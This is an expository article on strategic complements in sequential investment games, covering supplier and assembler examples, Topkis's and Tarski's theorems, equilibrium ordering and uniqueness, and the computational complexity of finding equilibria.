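# Strategic complementarity in sequential investment

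## Games in which agents invest in order

In game theory, the actions of two agents are strategic complements if, when one agent does more, it is best for the other to do at least as much as before. They are strategic substitutes if it is best for the other to do no more than before. When several parties spend money to guard against a loss, a reason for one to spend more is also a reason for the others if their spending is complementary, but leads the others to cut back if it is substitutable. Such parties are often arranged in an order, as when parts pass from a supplier to an assembler and on to a customer, and a fault early in the chain can reach everyone further down.

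A supplier makes a part, and an assembler builds it into a product. Each can spend money to make a failure on its own side less likely. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, mention two real cases. In 2007 Sanyo and Lenovo shared the cost of recalling laptop batteries with a faulty Sanyo design. The airbag maker Takata filed for bankruptcy after supplying defective airbags worldwide, so the carmakers had to bear part of the recall costs. When does more spending by the supplier make the assembler spend more?

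Whether more spending by the supplier encourages the assembler to spend depends on what the assembler's money buys. Suppose the assembler can spend 20 on better machinery, which raises its chance of building a sound product from 60% to 90%, and must pay 100 whenever it spoils a good part. The machinery is useful only if a good part arrives. If the supplier delivers a good part half the time, the machinery saves the assembler 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 on average, which is less than it costs. If the supplier spends more and delivers a good part 90% of the time, the average saving rises to 27, which is more than the machinery costs.

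Suppose the assembler can instead spend 20 on inspecting incoming parts. Inspection catches 60% of the bad ones, and a bad part that slips through costs 100. When half of the parts are bad, inspection saves 30 on average. When the supplier has spent enough to reduce the share of bad parts to a tenth, inspection saves only 6, which is less than it costs. So the supplier's spending is a complement to the assembler's machinery and a substitute for its inspections.

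### Basic terms

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each, which is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. In an investment problem, agent i's action is usually the amount of money xᵢ it spends, and its payoff uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) is minus the sum of its spending and its expected loss. The symbol x₋ᵢ stands for the spending of everyone except i.

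An agent's best response is any action that gives it the highest payoff given what the others do. The set BRᵢ(x₋ᵢ) contains every amount xᵢ that maximizes agent i's payoff uᵢ when the others spend x₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions x*, one for each agent, in which every xᵢ* belongs to BRᵢ(x₋ᵢ*), so no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

When agents move in order and see earlier moves, an agent needs a plan, not just an amount. The supplier picks x₁. The assembler's plan is a rule r that fixes its spending r(x₁) for every amount the supplier might choose. Nash equilibrium is too permissive here because it allows empty threats. The assembler could plan to spend nothing unless the supplier spends an enormous sum, even though carrying out this threat would hurt the assembler itself. If the supplier gave in, the assembler would never have to carry it out. A subgame-perfect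 equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each agent's plan to be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that the agents never reach. With two agents, this means that r(x₁) belongs to BR₂(x₁) for every possible x₁, and that the supplier's choice x₁* maximizes u₁(x₁, r(x₁)).

The usual way to find such an equilibrium is folding back, which means solving the last move first, putting its solution into the payoffs of the move before, and repeating. The same idea works when some agents choose simultaneously within a later part of the game. In that case, Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) solves each later part as a game of its own before turning to the earlier moves.

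### Three meanings of "sequential"

Writers on investment use the word "sequential" for at least three different arrangements.

Agents may be ordered by how losses spread and still choose at the same time. In the chain that Gudmundsson and colleagues study, a failure at any point makes every later agent fail too, so an agent's costs depend on what earlier agents spend but not on what later agents spend. All agents invest before anyone knows whether there will be a failure, and none can observe what the others spent. Because agents cannot react to failures or to each other's spending, Nash equilibrium is the natural solution.

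In other cases agents move in turn and see earlier spending, as when the assembler audits the supplier's factory before setting its own budget. The supplier can then influence the assembler's spending by changing its own. If the supplier benefits from the assembler's care, it has a reason to consider this influence that it would not have if its spending were hidden. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the natural solution concept here.

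All the agents may also invest in more than one round. The supplier and the assembler may both invest this year, look at the results, and both invest again next year. Feng and Sabarwal (2019), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2×2 Games*, study the smallest example, with two agents, two rounds, and two actions for each agent in each round. Even in this game, a plan has five entries, one action for the first round and one for the second round after each of the four possible first-round outcomes.

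A result about one of these arrangements does not automatically hold for another. Feng and Sabarwal found that the standard payoff conditions for complementarity, which many one-round games satisfy, almost never hold across the whole of a two-round game. The two-round games that meet them have measure zero, which means roughly that a game with randomly drawn payoffs would have no chance of meeting them. They also found that best responses still rise in a much larger class of two-round games, so complementarity is more common in these games than the standard conditions would suggest.

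When a game has several periods, whether it meets the conditions for complementarity can depend on how one measures an action. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, analyze an arms race between two countries. Their conditions hold if a country's action is its stock of weapons in each period but fail if the action is its new investment in each period, although both describe the same behavior.

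Results for simultaneous games sometimes carry over to sequential ones. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) studied how a firm's action in one market changes its rivals' behavior in a second. Their results were qualitatively the same whether the two markets operated simultaneously or one after the other, but they had to work out both cases to establish this.

### Increasing differences and Topkis's result

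Complementarity is a statement about best responses, and best responses are often hard to calculate. It is easier to look for a property of the payoff that makes them rise. The most common one is increasing differences: the gain from raising one's own action does not shrink when another's action rises. For the assembler, take any two levels of its own spending, a lower one x₂ and a higher one x₂′, and likewise two levels x₁ and x₁′ for the supplier. Increasing differences means that

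u₂(x₁′, x₂′) − u₂(x₁′, x₂) ≥ u₂(x₁, x₂′) − u₂(x₁, x₂).

Both sides of the inequality are the assembler's gain from raising its investment from x₂ to x₂′, but the supplier has invested more on the left side than on the right. If the payoff is smooth, the condition is equivalent to the cross-derivative never being negative, ∂²u₂/∂x₁∂x₂ ≥ 0.

In a supermodular game, every agent's payoff has increasing differences in its own action and the actions of others, and raising one component of an agent's action never reduces its gain from raising another. For example, if an assembler spends on both training and machinery, more training must not reduce the gain from more machinery. This second requirement holds trivially when each agent chooses a single amount. Milgrom and Roberts add technical conditions on continuity and on the sets of actions. When the action is a single amount of money, an interval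 that includes its lowest and highest points satisfies the condition on sets. The definition does not restrict the curvature of the payoff in an agent's own spending, so returns to spending may diminish, grow, or do each over different ranges.

*Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (Topkis, 1978) gave general conditions under which the best choice in an optimization problem rises with a parameter. In a game, the parameter is what the other agents do, so increasing differences make an agent's best response rise or stay the same when the others do more. The proof takes a few lines when spending is one-dimensional.

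Suppose the supplier's spending rises from L to H. Let a be a best response of the assembler at L, and b a best response at H. If b ≥ a, there is nothing to prove, so suppose b < a. Since a is a best response at L, u₂(L, a) − u₂(L, b) ≥ 0. By increasing differences, the gain from moving from b to a is at least as large at H, so u₂(H, a) − u₂(H, b) ≥ 0. But b is a best response at H, so this gain cannot be positive and must be zero. The gain at L is nonnegative and no larger than the gain at H, so it is also zero. Both a and b are therefore best responses at both L and H.

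Thus, if the assembler spends less when the supplier spends more, it can only be switching between equally good options. The assembler's highest and lowest best responses never fall as the supplier's spending rises. If the assembler's gain from spending more strictly increases with the supplier's spending, ties that allow such a switch cannot occur, so the assembler never spends less.

The range of amounts the assembler can invest may also change. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, states a version of the theorem in which the set of available choices depends on the parameter. The conclusion still holds if that set also moves upward as the parameter rises. The set would move upward, for example, if the assembler could borrow more once its supplier had invested.

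There is an older route through calculus, which Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, uses to introduce the subject. At a best response strictly inside the permitted range, the marginal payoff ∂u₂/∂x₂ is zero. Differentiating that equation gives the slope of the best response:

dx₂/dx₁ = −(∂²u₂/∂x₁∂x₂) / (∂²u₂/∂x₂²).

If returns to the assembler's own spending diminish, the denominator is negative, and the slope has the same sign as the cross-derivative. The formula also gives the strength of the reaction, but it requires smooth payoffs, diminishing returns and an interior solution. Topkis's argument requires none of these.

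Suppose the supplier delivers a good part with probability q, and the assembler succeeds with probability √x₂ if it spends x₂ million, where x₂ lies between 0 and 1. If the part is good but the assembler fails, the assembler loses 1 million. Its expected payoff, in millions, is −q(1 − √x₂) − x₂. Setting the marginal payoff, q/(2√x₂) − 1, to zero gives x₂ = q²/4. If the supplier's spending raises q from 0.4 to 0.8, the assembler's best response rises from 40,000 to 160,000.

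Increasing differences are sufficient for a rising best response but not necessary, and a weaker condition called single crossing often does the same work.

### Complementarity is not the same as a positive spillover

A positive spillover means that one agent's spending raises another's payoff, whatever its effect on the other's incentive to spend. The supplier's spending can therefore help the assembler while weakening the assembler's incentive to spend, as in the following example. The entries are the later agent's payoffs.

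| | Later agent idle | Later agent invests | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent does not spend | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier agent spends | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Earlier spending makes the later agent better off in either column, by 5 if the later agent is idle and by 3 if it invests. But it reduces the later agent's gain from investing from 3 to 1, so the actions are substitutes. With these payoffs, the later agent invests in both cases, and an observer would see no reaction. If investing cost 2 more, the gains would be 1 and −1, and the later agent would invest only when the earlier one had not.

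The opposite combination is possible too. Return to the assembler that can buy machinery for 20, and suppose that it pays 100 if it spoils a good part but nothing if the part never arrives. Its payoffs are then minus its expected costs:

| | Assembler idle | Assembler invests | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers 50% of the time | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| Supplier delivers 90% of the time | −36 | −29 | 7 |

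A more reliable supplier leaves the assembler worse off in both columns, because the assembler has more chances to make a costly mistake of its own. But it also raises the assembler's gain from investing from −5 to 7, so the actions are complements even though the spillover is negative. Gudmundsson and colleagues find this pattern in their chain under a rule that makes the first agent to fail pay for all the losses that follow. Later agents would prefer earlier ones to fail, but they still invest more when earlier ones invest more.

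Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, study why whole economies can get stuck at low levels of activity. They distinguish spillovers, which are interactions at the level of payoffs, from complementarities, which are interactions at the level of strategies. If V is an agent's payoff, with its own action as the first argument and the action of everyone else as the second, a positive spillover is V₂ > 0 and strategic complementarity is V₁₂ > 0. In their model, where all agents are alike, a positive spillover implies that a coordinated increase in everyone's action would make all of them better off. Whether an increase in one agent's action would lead the others to increase theirs depends instead on the sign of V₁₂.

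Looking at total profits instead of marginal profits can reverse a conclusion about investment. According to Bulow and colleagues, earlier studies of market entry had looked at the total profits of potential entrants and stressed the use of excess capacity. Bulow and colleagues looked instead at the marginal profits of established competitors, and showed that firms whose actions are strategic complements will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs. They also found that the kind of competition does not by itself determine whether actions are strategic complements. Price competition with linear demand produces complements, and so does quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity.

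### Origins of the theory

Complementarity is an older idea than game theory. Vives traces it to Edgeworth, who in 1881 described it for a single decision-maker, for whom the marginal value of one action increases with the level of their other actions. Topkis supplied the mathematics of increasing solutions in 1978 and applied it to games in a 1979 paper, which introduced supermodular games and showed that their best responses are increasing.

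Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term "strategic complements" in a paper that circulated in 1983 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985. They studied competition between firms and did not start from Topkis's theory. Vives brought the mathematics of that theory into economics in work from 1985 and 1990. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) credit that work and the 1990 article by Milgrom and Roberts with developing the theory further and applying it to economic problems.

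Milgrom and Roberts slightly relaxed the definition of a supermodular game and showed that many existing models fit it, including models of bank runs, technology adoption and arms races. They also pointed to an example of investment that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet modeled as a game. In 1954 the economist Tibor Scitovsky had described railroad and steel companies in a developing country, where a new steel plant is worth more if there are more railroads, and vice versa.

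## What strategic complements guarantee about equilibrium

Suppose that Scitovsky's railroad and steel company choose their investments at the same time, each at level 0, 1 or 2. Each company gets twice the lower of the two levels, minus its own level. Its payoffs are:

| Own level | Other at 0 | Other at 1 | Other at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The gain from moving from level 0 to level 1 is −1 if the other company is at level 0, and 1 if it is at level 1 or 2. The gain from moving from level 1 to level 2 is −1 if the other company is at level 0 or 1, and 1 if it is at level 2. Neither gain falls as the other company's level rises, so the payoffs have increasing differences and the game is supermodular. Each company does best by matching the other, so (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) are all equilibria. Each company's payoff in them is 0, 1 and 2,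 respectively.

Every supermodular game has at least one equilibrium, and its equilibria include a highest and a lowest one, as they do here. But there may be several equilibria, and the agents may be stuck at a bad one.

### Tarski's theorem and the existence of equilibrium

The existence proof relies on a theorem about ordered sets that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1955. One list of investments is higher than another if no agent invests less in it and at least one invests more. Some lists can't be compared, such as (1,2) and (2,1), because the railroad invests less in the first but the steel company invests more. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every nonempty collection of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the set. In the railroad game, the least upper bound of (1,2) and (2,1) is (2,2), and the greatest lower bound is (1,1). If each agent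 chooses from a finite set of amounts, or from an interval that includes its endpoints, the possible lists of investments form a complete lattice.

Let f be an order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). By Tarski's theorem, f has a fixed point, meaning an x with f(x) = x, and its fixed points form a complete lattice.

To prove that a highest fixed point exists, let U be the set of all x with x ≤ f(x), which contains at least the lowest member of the lattice, and let s be the least upper bound of U. For any x in U, x ≤ s, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s). Thus f(s) is an upper bound of U, and since s is the least one, s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), so f(s) is also in U and f(s) ≤ s. The two inequalities give f(s) = s. Every other fixed point belongs to U, so none is higher than s.

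In a game, let f(x) be the list of every agent's highest best response to x. Topkis's result implies that f preserves the order, so f has a highest fixed point s. Every agent plays a best response at s, so s is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the highest equilibrium, because in any equilibrium y, each agent plays a best response, which cannot exceed its highest best response. Hence y ≤ f(y), so y is in U and y ≤ s. The same argument with lowest best responses gives the lowest equilibrium.

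These are equilibria in pure strategies, so each agent picks a definite amount instead of randomizing. Other proofs of their existence usually require best responses that do not jump. Economists ensure this by assuming that payoffs are concave, or at least have a single peak, in the agent's own action. Investment often violates that assumption because it comes in lumps. A steel company may prefer to build nothing until there are enough railroads, and then build a large plant at once.

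Tarski's theorem allows jumps in the best response because complementarity ensures that they go upward. For two identical companies, this can be shown on a graph of one company's best response against the other's investment, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. At the left edge, the best response is on or above the diagonal, since neither company can invest less than the minimum. At the right edge, it is on or below the diagonal, since neither can invest more than the maximum. To cross the diagonal without meeting it, the best response would have to jump down, which complementarity rules out.

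### How equilibria are ordered

If two agents each choose a single amount and always have a unique best response, their equilibria can be ranked from lowest to highest. When the railroad invests more in one equilibrium than in another, the steel company is responding to a higher investment, so it invests at least as much.

With more agents, two equilibria may not be comparable, but the set of equilibria is still a complete lattice. For any two equilibria there is a highest equilibrium below both and a lowest equilibrium above both. Vives and Vravosinos credit this result to Vives and to a 1994 paper by Lin Zhou. Tarski's theorem applies only to single-valued functions, so it does not prove the result on its own when agents have several best responses. Zhou extended the theorem to that case.

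The lattice result does not show how to find the equilibria above and below a given pair. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives a method and illustrates it with six agents on a network. A central agent has three neighbors. One neighbor has no other links, and each of the other two is linked to one further agent, so the network has one short arm and two long ones. Suppose that an agent invests if more than 60% of its neighbors do. There are then four equilibria. In the lowest, nobody invests, and in the highest, everybody does. In each of the other two, everyone invests except the two agents on one of the long arms.

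The center and the short arm invest in both of these middle equilibria, but the outcome in which only they invest is not an equilibrium. Only a third of the center's neighbors would be investing, so the center would stop, and then the short arm would stop too. The highest equilibrium below both is therefore the one in which nobody invests. In the same way, Neary's method starts with the lower of each agent's two actions and lets agents revise downward, one at a time, until none wants to go lower. To find the lowest equilibrium above a pair, it starts with the higher actions and lets agents revise upward. The order in which agents revise does not matter. Neary proves this for games with two actions per agent and unique best responses, and notes that it extends to larger ordered sets of actions.

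### Repeated best responses and dominated choices

Suppose all agents start at the top of their ranges and keep switching to their highest best responses. The first switch cannot raise anyone's investment. Since best responses rise and fall with the others' investments, every later switch also lowers investments or leaves them unchanged. If payoffs are continuous, the agents converge to the highest equilibrium. If they instead start at the bottom and switch to their lowest best responses, they climb to the lowest equilibrium.

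This process also describes what agents can rule out by reasoning alone. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Let a be an agent's highest best response when everyone else invests the maximum. Any larger amount z then gives a lower payoff than a. By increasing differences, the gain from moving from a to z is no larger when the others invest less, so a strictly dominates z, and the agent can rule z out. By the same argument, the agent can rule out every amount below its lowest best response to the others' minimum. Once all agents have narrowed their ranges this way, they can repeat the argument on the amounts that remain.

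Milgrom and Roberts proved that repeated deletion shrinks the ranges until their endpoints are the highest and lowest equilibria. Everything that survives lies between the two, including every equilibrium in which agents randomize. They also proved that, as agents learn, their investments stay between the lowest and highest equilibria in the long run if each agent eventually chooses only amounts that make sense given what the others have done recently. This includes agents who expect the others to repeat their last action and agents who update beliefs by Bayes' rule.

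*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) extends the dominance result to agents who have private information and underestimate how much other agents' actions depend on what those agents privately know. With strategic complements, equilibrium and step-by-step reasoning again give the same upper and lower bounds.

In the railroad game, these bounds don't rule out any level. Each level is the best response to the same level by the other company, so no level is dominated, and the highest and lowest equilibria are at the top and bottom of the range.

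Adjustment that converges from the top and bottom may not converge from other starting points. If the companies start at (0,2) and both switch at once to match each other, they alternate between (2,0) and (0,2) forever. If only the railroad revises, they reach (2,2), and if only the steel company does, they reach (0,0).

Neary shows how to find the limits of such adjustment from any starting point, when agents revise one at a time in any order. Letting agents revise only downward until nobody wants to, and then only upward, gives the lowest equilibrium they can reach. Doing the reverse gives the highest. From (0,2), the two procedures end at (0,0) and (2,2). Some equilibria between these limits may be out of reach, as (1,1) is here, because whichever company revises first goes straight to 0 or 2. As agents revise, the limits can only move closer together, even if several revise at once. Because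 these limits depend on where the agents start, they can be much narrower than the bounds Milgrom and Roberts found, which apply to the whole game.

### The effect of stronger incentives

Suppose a government pays the railroad a bonus of 1.5 for any level above 0. If the steel company is at 0, the railroad now gets 0.5 from level 1, up from −1, so it no longer wants to stay at 0. Its best responses to the steel company's levels of 0, 1 and 2 are now 1, 1 and 2. (0,0) is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but (1,1) and (2,2) still are, so the lowest equilibrium has risen and the highest has stayed the same.

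If the companies start at (0,0), the railroad moves to 1. The steel company gets no bonus, but it follows because the railroad has invested. The government can then withdraw the bonus without undoing its effect, because (1,1) is an equilibrium of the original game.

Milgrom and Roberts proved in general that if a change never reduces any agent's gain from raising its action, the highest and lowest equilibria rise or stay the same. In the proof of Tarski's theorem, the highest equilibrium is the least upper bound of the lists x that satisfy x ≤ f(x). The change does not lower best responses, so it removes no lists from this set, and the least upper bound cannot fall.

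The result does not cover middle equilibria. Suppose that two identical companies have an S-shaped best response that crosses the diagonal three times. At the middle crossing, the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, so raising the curve moves that crossing toward lower investment. But the companies would not move to this lower equilibrium. According to Vives and Vravosinos, agents who start at any of the original equilibria and repeatedly play best responses to the new incentives end up at an equilibrium at least as high. They also cite Federico Echenique's result that an equilibrium is unstable if it moves continuously in the opposite direction to the incentives.

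### Which equilibrium is best

With positive spillovers, every agent prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one. Suppose that y and z are equilibria with y ≥ z. Then

uᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The first inequality holds because yᵢ is a best response to y₋ᵢ, and the second because the others invest more under y than under z. So the highest equilibrium is best for everyone and the lowest is worst. If more investment by others helps some agents and harms the rest, the first group prefers the highest equilibrium and the second prefers the lowest. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the widest adoption of a new technology is best for users whom the old technology served badly and worst for those whom the old one served well.

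The best equilibrium can still be inefficient. Suppose now that the railroad and the steel company can each invest any amount from 0 to 3. A company that invests x while the other invests y earns x(1 + y) and pays x². Its best response is (1 + y)/2, so the only equilibrium is for both to invest 1, and each gets 1. If both invested 2, each would get 2, but either could then get 2.25 by cutting its own investment to 1.5.

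Milgrom and Roberts note that, even at the highest equilibrium, everyone would be better off if all agents invested slightly more, provided that payoffs are smooth, spillovers are strictly positive and every agent is investing less than its maximum. At that equilibrium, a small increase in an agent's own investment has almost no effect on its payoff, but the same increase by the others raises it.

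Complementarity also does nothing to make agents choose the best equilibrium, though a stricter form of reasoning sometimes does. *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (Sobel, 2019) gives an example in which the first agent has three actions and the second has two. Each cell shows the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent low | Second agent high |
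|---|---|---|
| First agent low | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent middle | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| First agent high | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents choosing low is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing high. No action is strictly dominated, but low is weakly dominated by middle for the first agent, because its payoff is never higher and is sometimes lower. Once we delete low for the first agent, the second always prefers high, and then the first does too. Sobel proved that in finite games with complementarities, the highest and lowest action profiles that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions are again equilibria. This deletion removes nothing in the railroad game with three levels, because each level is the only best response to the other agent choosing that level.

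### When there is only one equilibrium

In the example with investments from 0 to 3, a company that sees the other invest one more unit invests half a unit more, so its best response has a slope of 1/2. When the slopes are below one, there can be only one equilibrium.

With strategic complements, there is only one equilibrium if each agent's best response is unique and its slopes with respect to the other agents' investments add up to less than one. Suppose there were more than one equilibrium. Then the highest and lowest equilibria would differ. Let D be the largest difference in any agent's investment between the two. The other agents' investments differ by at most D, so the investment of the agent with the largest difference must differ by less than D, which is a contradiction.

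A version of this condition, known as a dominant diagonal, is stated in terms of payoffs. It requires that diminishing returns to an agent's own action outweigh the sum of the cross-derivatives between that action and each other agent's action. Milgrom and Roberts use it to show that price competition has a unique equilibrium under several common demand functions.

With two agents, the equilibrium is unique if the product of their best-response slopes is below one. Under one-way dependence, the earlier agent ignores the later one, so one slope is zero and the condition holds however steep the other is. In the railroad game with three levels, each company matches the other one for one, so both slopes equal one and the condition fails.

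A supermodular game with a unique equilibrium is dominance-solvable. Repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions leaves only actions between the lowest and highest equilibria, and if those are the same, only one outcome remains. In the example, each company starts with the range from 0 to 3. The best response to 0 is 0.5 and the best response to 3 is 2, so each company deletes everything outside 0.5 to 2. The next two rounds narrow the range to 0.75 to 1.5 and then 0.875 to 1.25. After ten rounds, only investments between about 0.999 and 1.002 remain. The companies can find the equilibrium by reasoning about each other's payoffs, without assuming that they will play an equilibrium. In games without complementarity, a unique equilibrium does not guarantee dominance solvability.

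### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Repeated best responses starting from the lowest levels always reach an equilibrium when there are finitely many levels, but this may take many rounds because each round may raise only one agent by one level. With two agents and a million levels each, it could take almost two million rounds.

*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) describes a much faster method for two agents who each choose a single amount. The method starts with the middle level for the second agent, finds the first agent's best response to it, and then finds the second agent's best response to that. If the result is above the middle level, there is an equilibrium in the upper half of the range, and if it is below, there is one in the lower half. Each step halves the range, so a million levels take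 about 20 steps.

This finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the highest or lowest one. Etessami and colleagues proved that finding either of those is NP-hard even with two such agents, so a fast method would also solve a large class of difficult search problems. Their proof translates a logical formula into a game. Each level except the top one stands for a way of assigning "true" or "false" to the formula's variables. The first agent always copies the second. The second stays at the first agent's level if that assignment makes the formula true, and otherwise goes one level higher. The top level is always an equilibrium, and a lower one exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. Finding the lowest equilibrium therefore shows whether such an assignment exists.

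They also report a result by Chuangyin Dang, Qi Qi and Yinyu Ye that checking whether a fixed point is unique is about equally hard. This makes simple sufficient conditions, such as slopes below one, especially useful.

Finding even one equilibrium becomes hard when there are many choices. Etessami and colleagues showed that it is computationally equivalent to finding a fixed point that Tarski's theorem guarantees. Researchers measure the difficulty by how many times an algorithm must evaluate the function. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, found nearly matching upper and lower bounds on this number. For k choices with n levels each, it is a power of log n whose exponent grows in proportion to log k, though their algorithm also has a factor of 5ᵏ. In the best earlier algorithms, the exponent grew in proportion to k. With 64 choices, the new algorithm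 reduces the exponent from 22 to 6.

The lower bound rules out any algorithm whose number of evaluations is polynomial in k and log n, even when the fixed point is unique. So a game can be hard to solve even if it has a single equilibrium that agents could in principle find by deleting dominated actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* that quantum computers also need more than polynomially many evaluations when the number of levels grows exponentially with the number of choices.

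These limits apply to algorithms that can only evaluate best responses at chosen points. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, showed that even when the formulas behind the best responses are known, there is no polynomial-time algorithm if any one of several assumptions about the hardness of other problems holds. Some of these assumptions are standard in cryptography.

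All these results concern the worst case, and they require many interacting choices with many possible levels. When each of n agents only decides whether to invest, Neary's two one-way procedures reach an equilibrium from any starting point after at most 2n individual revisions.

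## How to prove that a model has strategic complements

To prove that earlier spending is a strategic complement to later spending, a modeler defines what counts as "more" for each agent, writes down the later agent's payoff, and checks whether that payoff has increasing differences. If it does, Topkis's result completes the proof. If it does not, a weaker condition may still suffice. One example of a rise in earlier spending that lowers the later agent's best response refutes complementarity.

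The first step is to fix an order on actions, because whether the model has strategic complements can depend on the order, as it did in the arms race. Vives and Vravosinos point out that if modelers could choose the order after finding the equilibria, most games would have strategic complements, but knowing that a game had them would predict very little. When each agent chooses an amount of money, the natural order is from less to more.

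### Signing the cross-derivative

Suppose the assembler's spending pays for both machinery and inspection. The supplier spends x₁ and delivers a good part with probability q(x₁), which rises with x₁. The assembler spends x₂ million, between 0 and 1. It then builds a good part into a sound product with probability √x₂, and catches a bad part with probability ½√x₂. It loses L million if it spoils a good part and M million if it misses a bad one. Its payoff is

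u₂ = −qL(1 − √x₂) − (1 − q)M(1 − ½√x₂) − x₂.

The marginal payoff of the assembler's own spending is

∂u₂/∂x₂ = [qL + ½(1 − q)M] / (2√x₂) − 1,

and differentiating this with respect to x₁ gives the cross-derivative,

∂²u₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = q′(x₁)(L − ½M) / (2√x₂).

It has the same sign as L − ½M. The supplier's spending is therefore a complement to the assembler's if spoiling a good part costs at least half as much as missing a bad one, and a substitute otherwise.

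Sarver (2021), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, lists two equivalent tests that use first derivatives instead of the second derivative: ∂u₂/∂x₂ never falls as x₁ rises, or ∂u₂/∂x₁ never falls as x₂ rises. The second test is useful when the later agent has only a few plant sizes to choose from but earlier spending varies smoothly. It requires that a small increase in earlier spending be worth at least as much to an agent with a large plant as to one with a small plant.

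When a payoff function has a kink, checking the cross-derivative only where it exists is not enough to prove increasing differences. The payoffs min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂) both have a cross-derivative of zero everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂, where it does not exist, but only min has increasing differences. With min, an extra unit of own spending x₂ raises the payoff only while x₂ is below x₁, so higher earlier spending x₁ widens the range where it does. With max, the extra unit raises the payoff only once x₂ is above x₁, so higher earlier spending narrows that range.

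When both agents choose from a list of levels, the modeler can compare payoffs directly. These are a later agent's payoffs at three levels of earlier spending:

| | Own level 0 | Own level 1 | Own level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier level 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Earlier level 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier level 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Any two neighboring rows and two neighboring columns form a block. Its cross-difference is the gain from moving right in the lower row minus the gain from the same move in the upper row. The cross-difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 in the top left block and 1, 1 and 2 in the other three. None of these is negative, so the payoff has increasing differences. The best response rises from 0 to 1 to 2.

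Checking neighboring levels is enough because the cross-difference of a larger rectangle is the sum of the cross-differences of the blocks inside it. Moving from level 0 to level 2 changes the payoff by −3 in the top row and by 3 in the bottom row. The difference, 6, equals the sum of the four blocks' cross-differences, 2 + 1 + 1 + 2. With ten levels for each agent, this reduces the number of comparisons from 2,025 to 81. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) uses a strict version of this block condition to define a supermodular game.

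One negative block, or one point with a negative cross-derivative, disproves increasing differences. The model may still have strategic complements, because the best response may never come near that block or point.

### Corners, jumps and the size of the response

Once the modeler knows the sign of the response, the first-order condition gives its size. If L = M = 1 in the assembler's payoff, setting the marginal payoff to zero gives x₂ = (1 + q)²/16. When the supplier raises q from 0.4 to 0.8, the assembler's spending rises from 122,500 to 202,500. If missing a bad part instead costs 4 million, x₂ = (2 − q)²/4, and the same increase in q lowers spending from 640,000 to 360,000.

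These formulas hold only while the solution is inside the permitted range. If the assembler in the first case can't spend more than 150,000, its spending hits that limit once q reaches about 0.55 and stays there at higher q. The best response still never falls, but its slope there is zero, not the positive number the formula gives.

Sarver warns that a first-order condition can also identify the worst choice instead of the best. Let the later agent's payoff be x₂² − (1.5 − x₁)x₂, with both amounts between 0 and 1. The marginal payoff is zero at x₂ = (1.5 − x₁)/2, which falls as x₁ rises. But returns to own spending are increasing, so this point is a minimum. The agent's best choice is 0 when x₁ is below 0.5 and 1 when x₁ is above it, so the best response jumps up as x₁ rises, in the direction that the cross-derivative of 1 implies.

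Fixed costs create another kind of jump. Suppose that the assembler, with L = M = 1 and no spending limit, must pay a setup cost before its other spending has any effect. Without the setup cost, it would spend 122,500 at q = 0.4 and 202,500 at q = 0.8, and its gain over staying idle would happen to equal the amount it spends. If the setup cost is 150,000 in both cases, the assembler stays idle at q = 0.4 and spends 202,500 at q = 0.8, so its best response still rises. But if the supplier's improved parts require new tooling, which raises the setup cost from 100,000 to 250,000, the assembler spends 122,500 at q = 0.4 and nothing at q = 0.8, so its best response falls.

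The cross-derivative is positive at every positive amount in both versions, so it cannot distinguish them. Proving complementarity also requires comparing spending nothing with spending a little. For a cost of this form, Sarver's condition is that neither the fixed cost nor the marginal cost rises with the parameter, which here is earlier spending.

### Operations that preserve increasing differences

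Payoffs usually have several terms, which are easier to check separately. Increasing differences is an inequality between differences in payoffs, so it still holds when you add two payoffs that satisfy it or multiply one by a positive number. A term that depends on only one agent's spending cancels out. The assembler's own cost term, −x₂, therefore doesn't affect the check, and wouldn't even if it were nonlinear in x₂.

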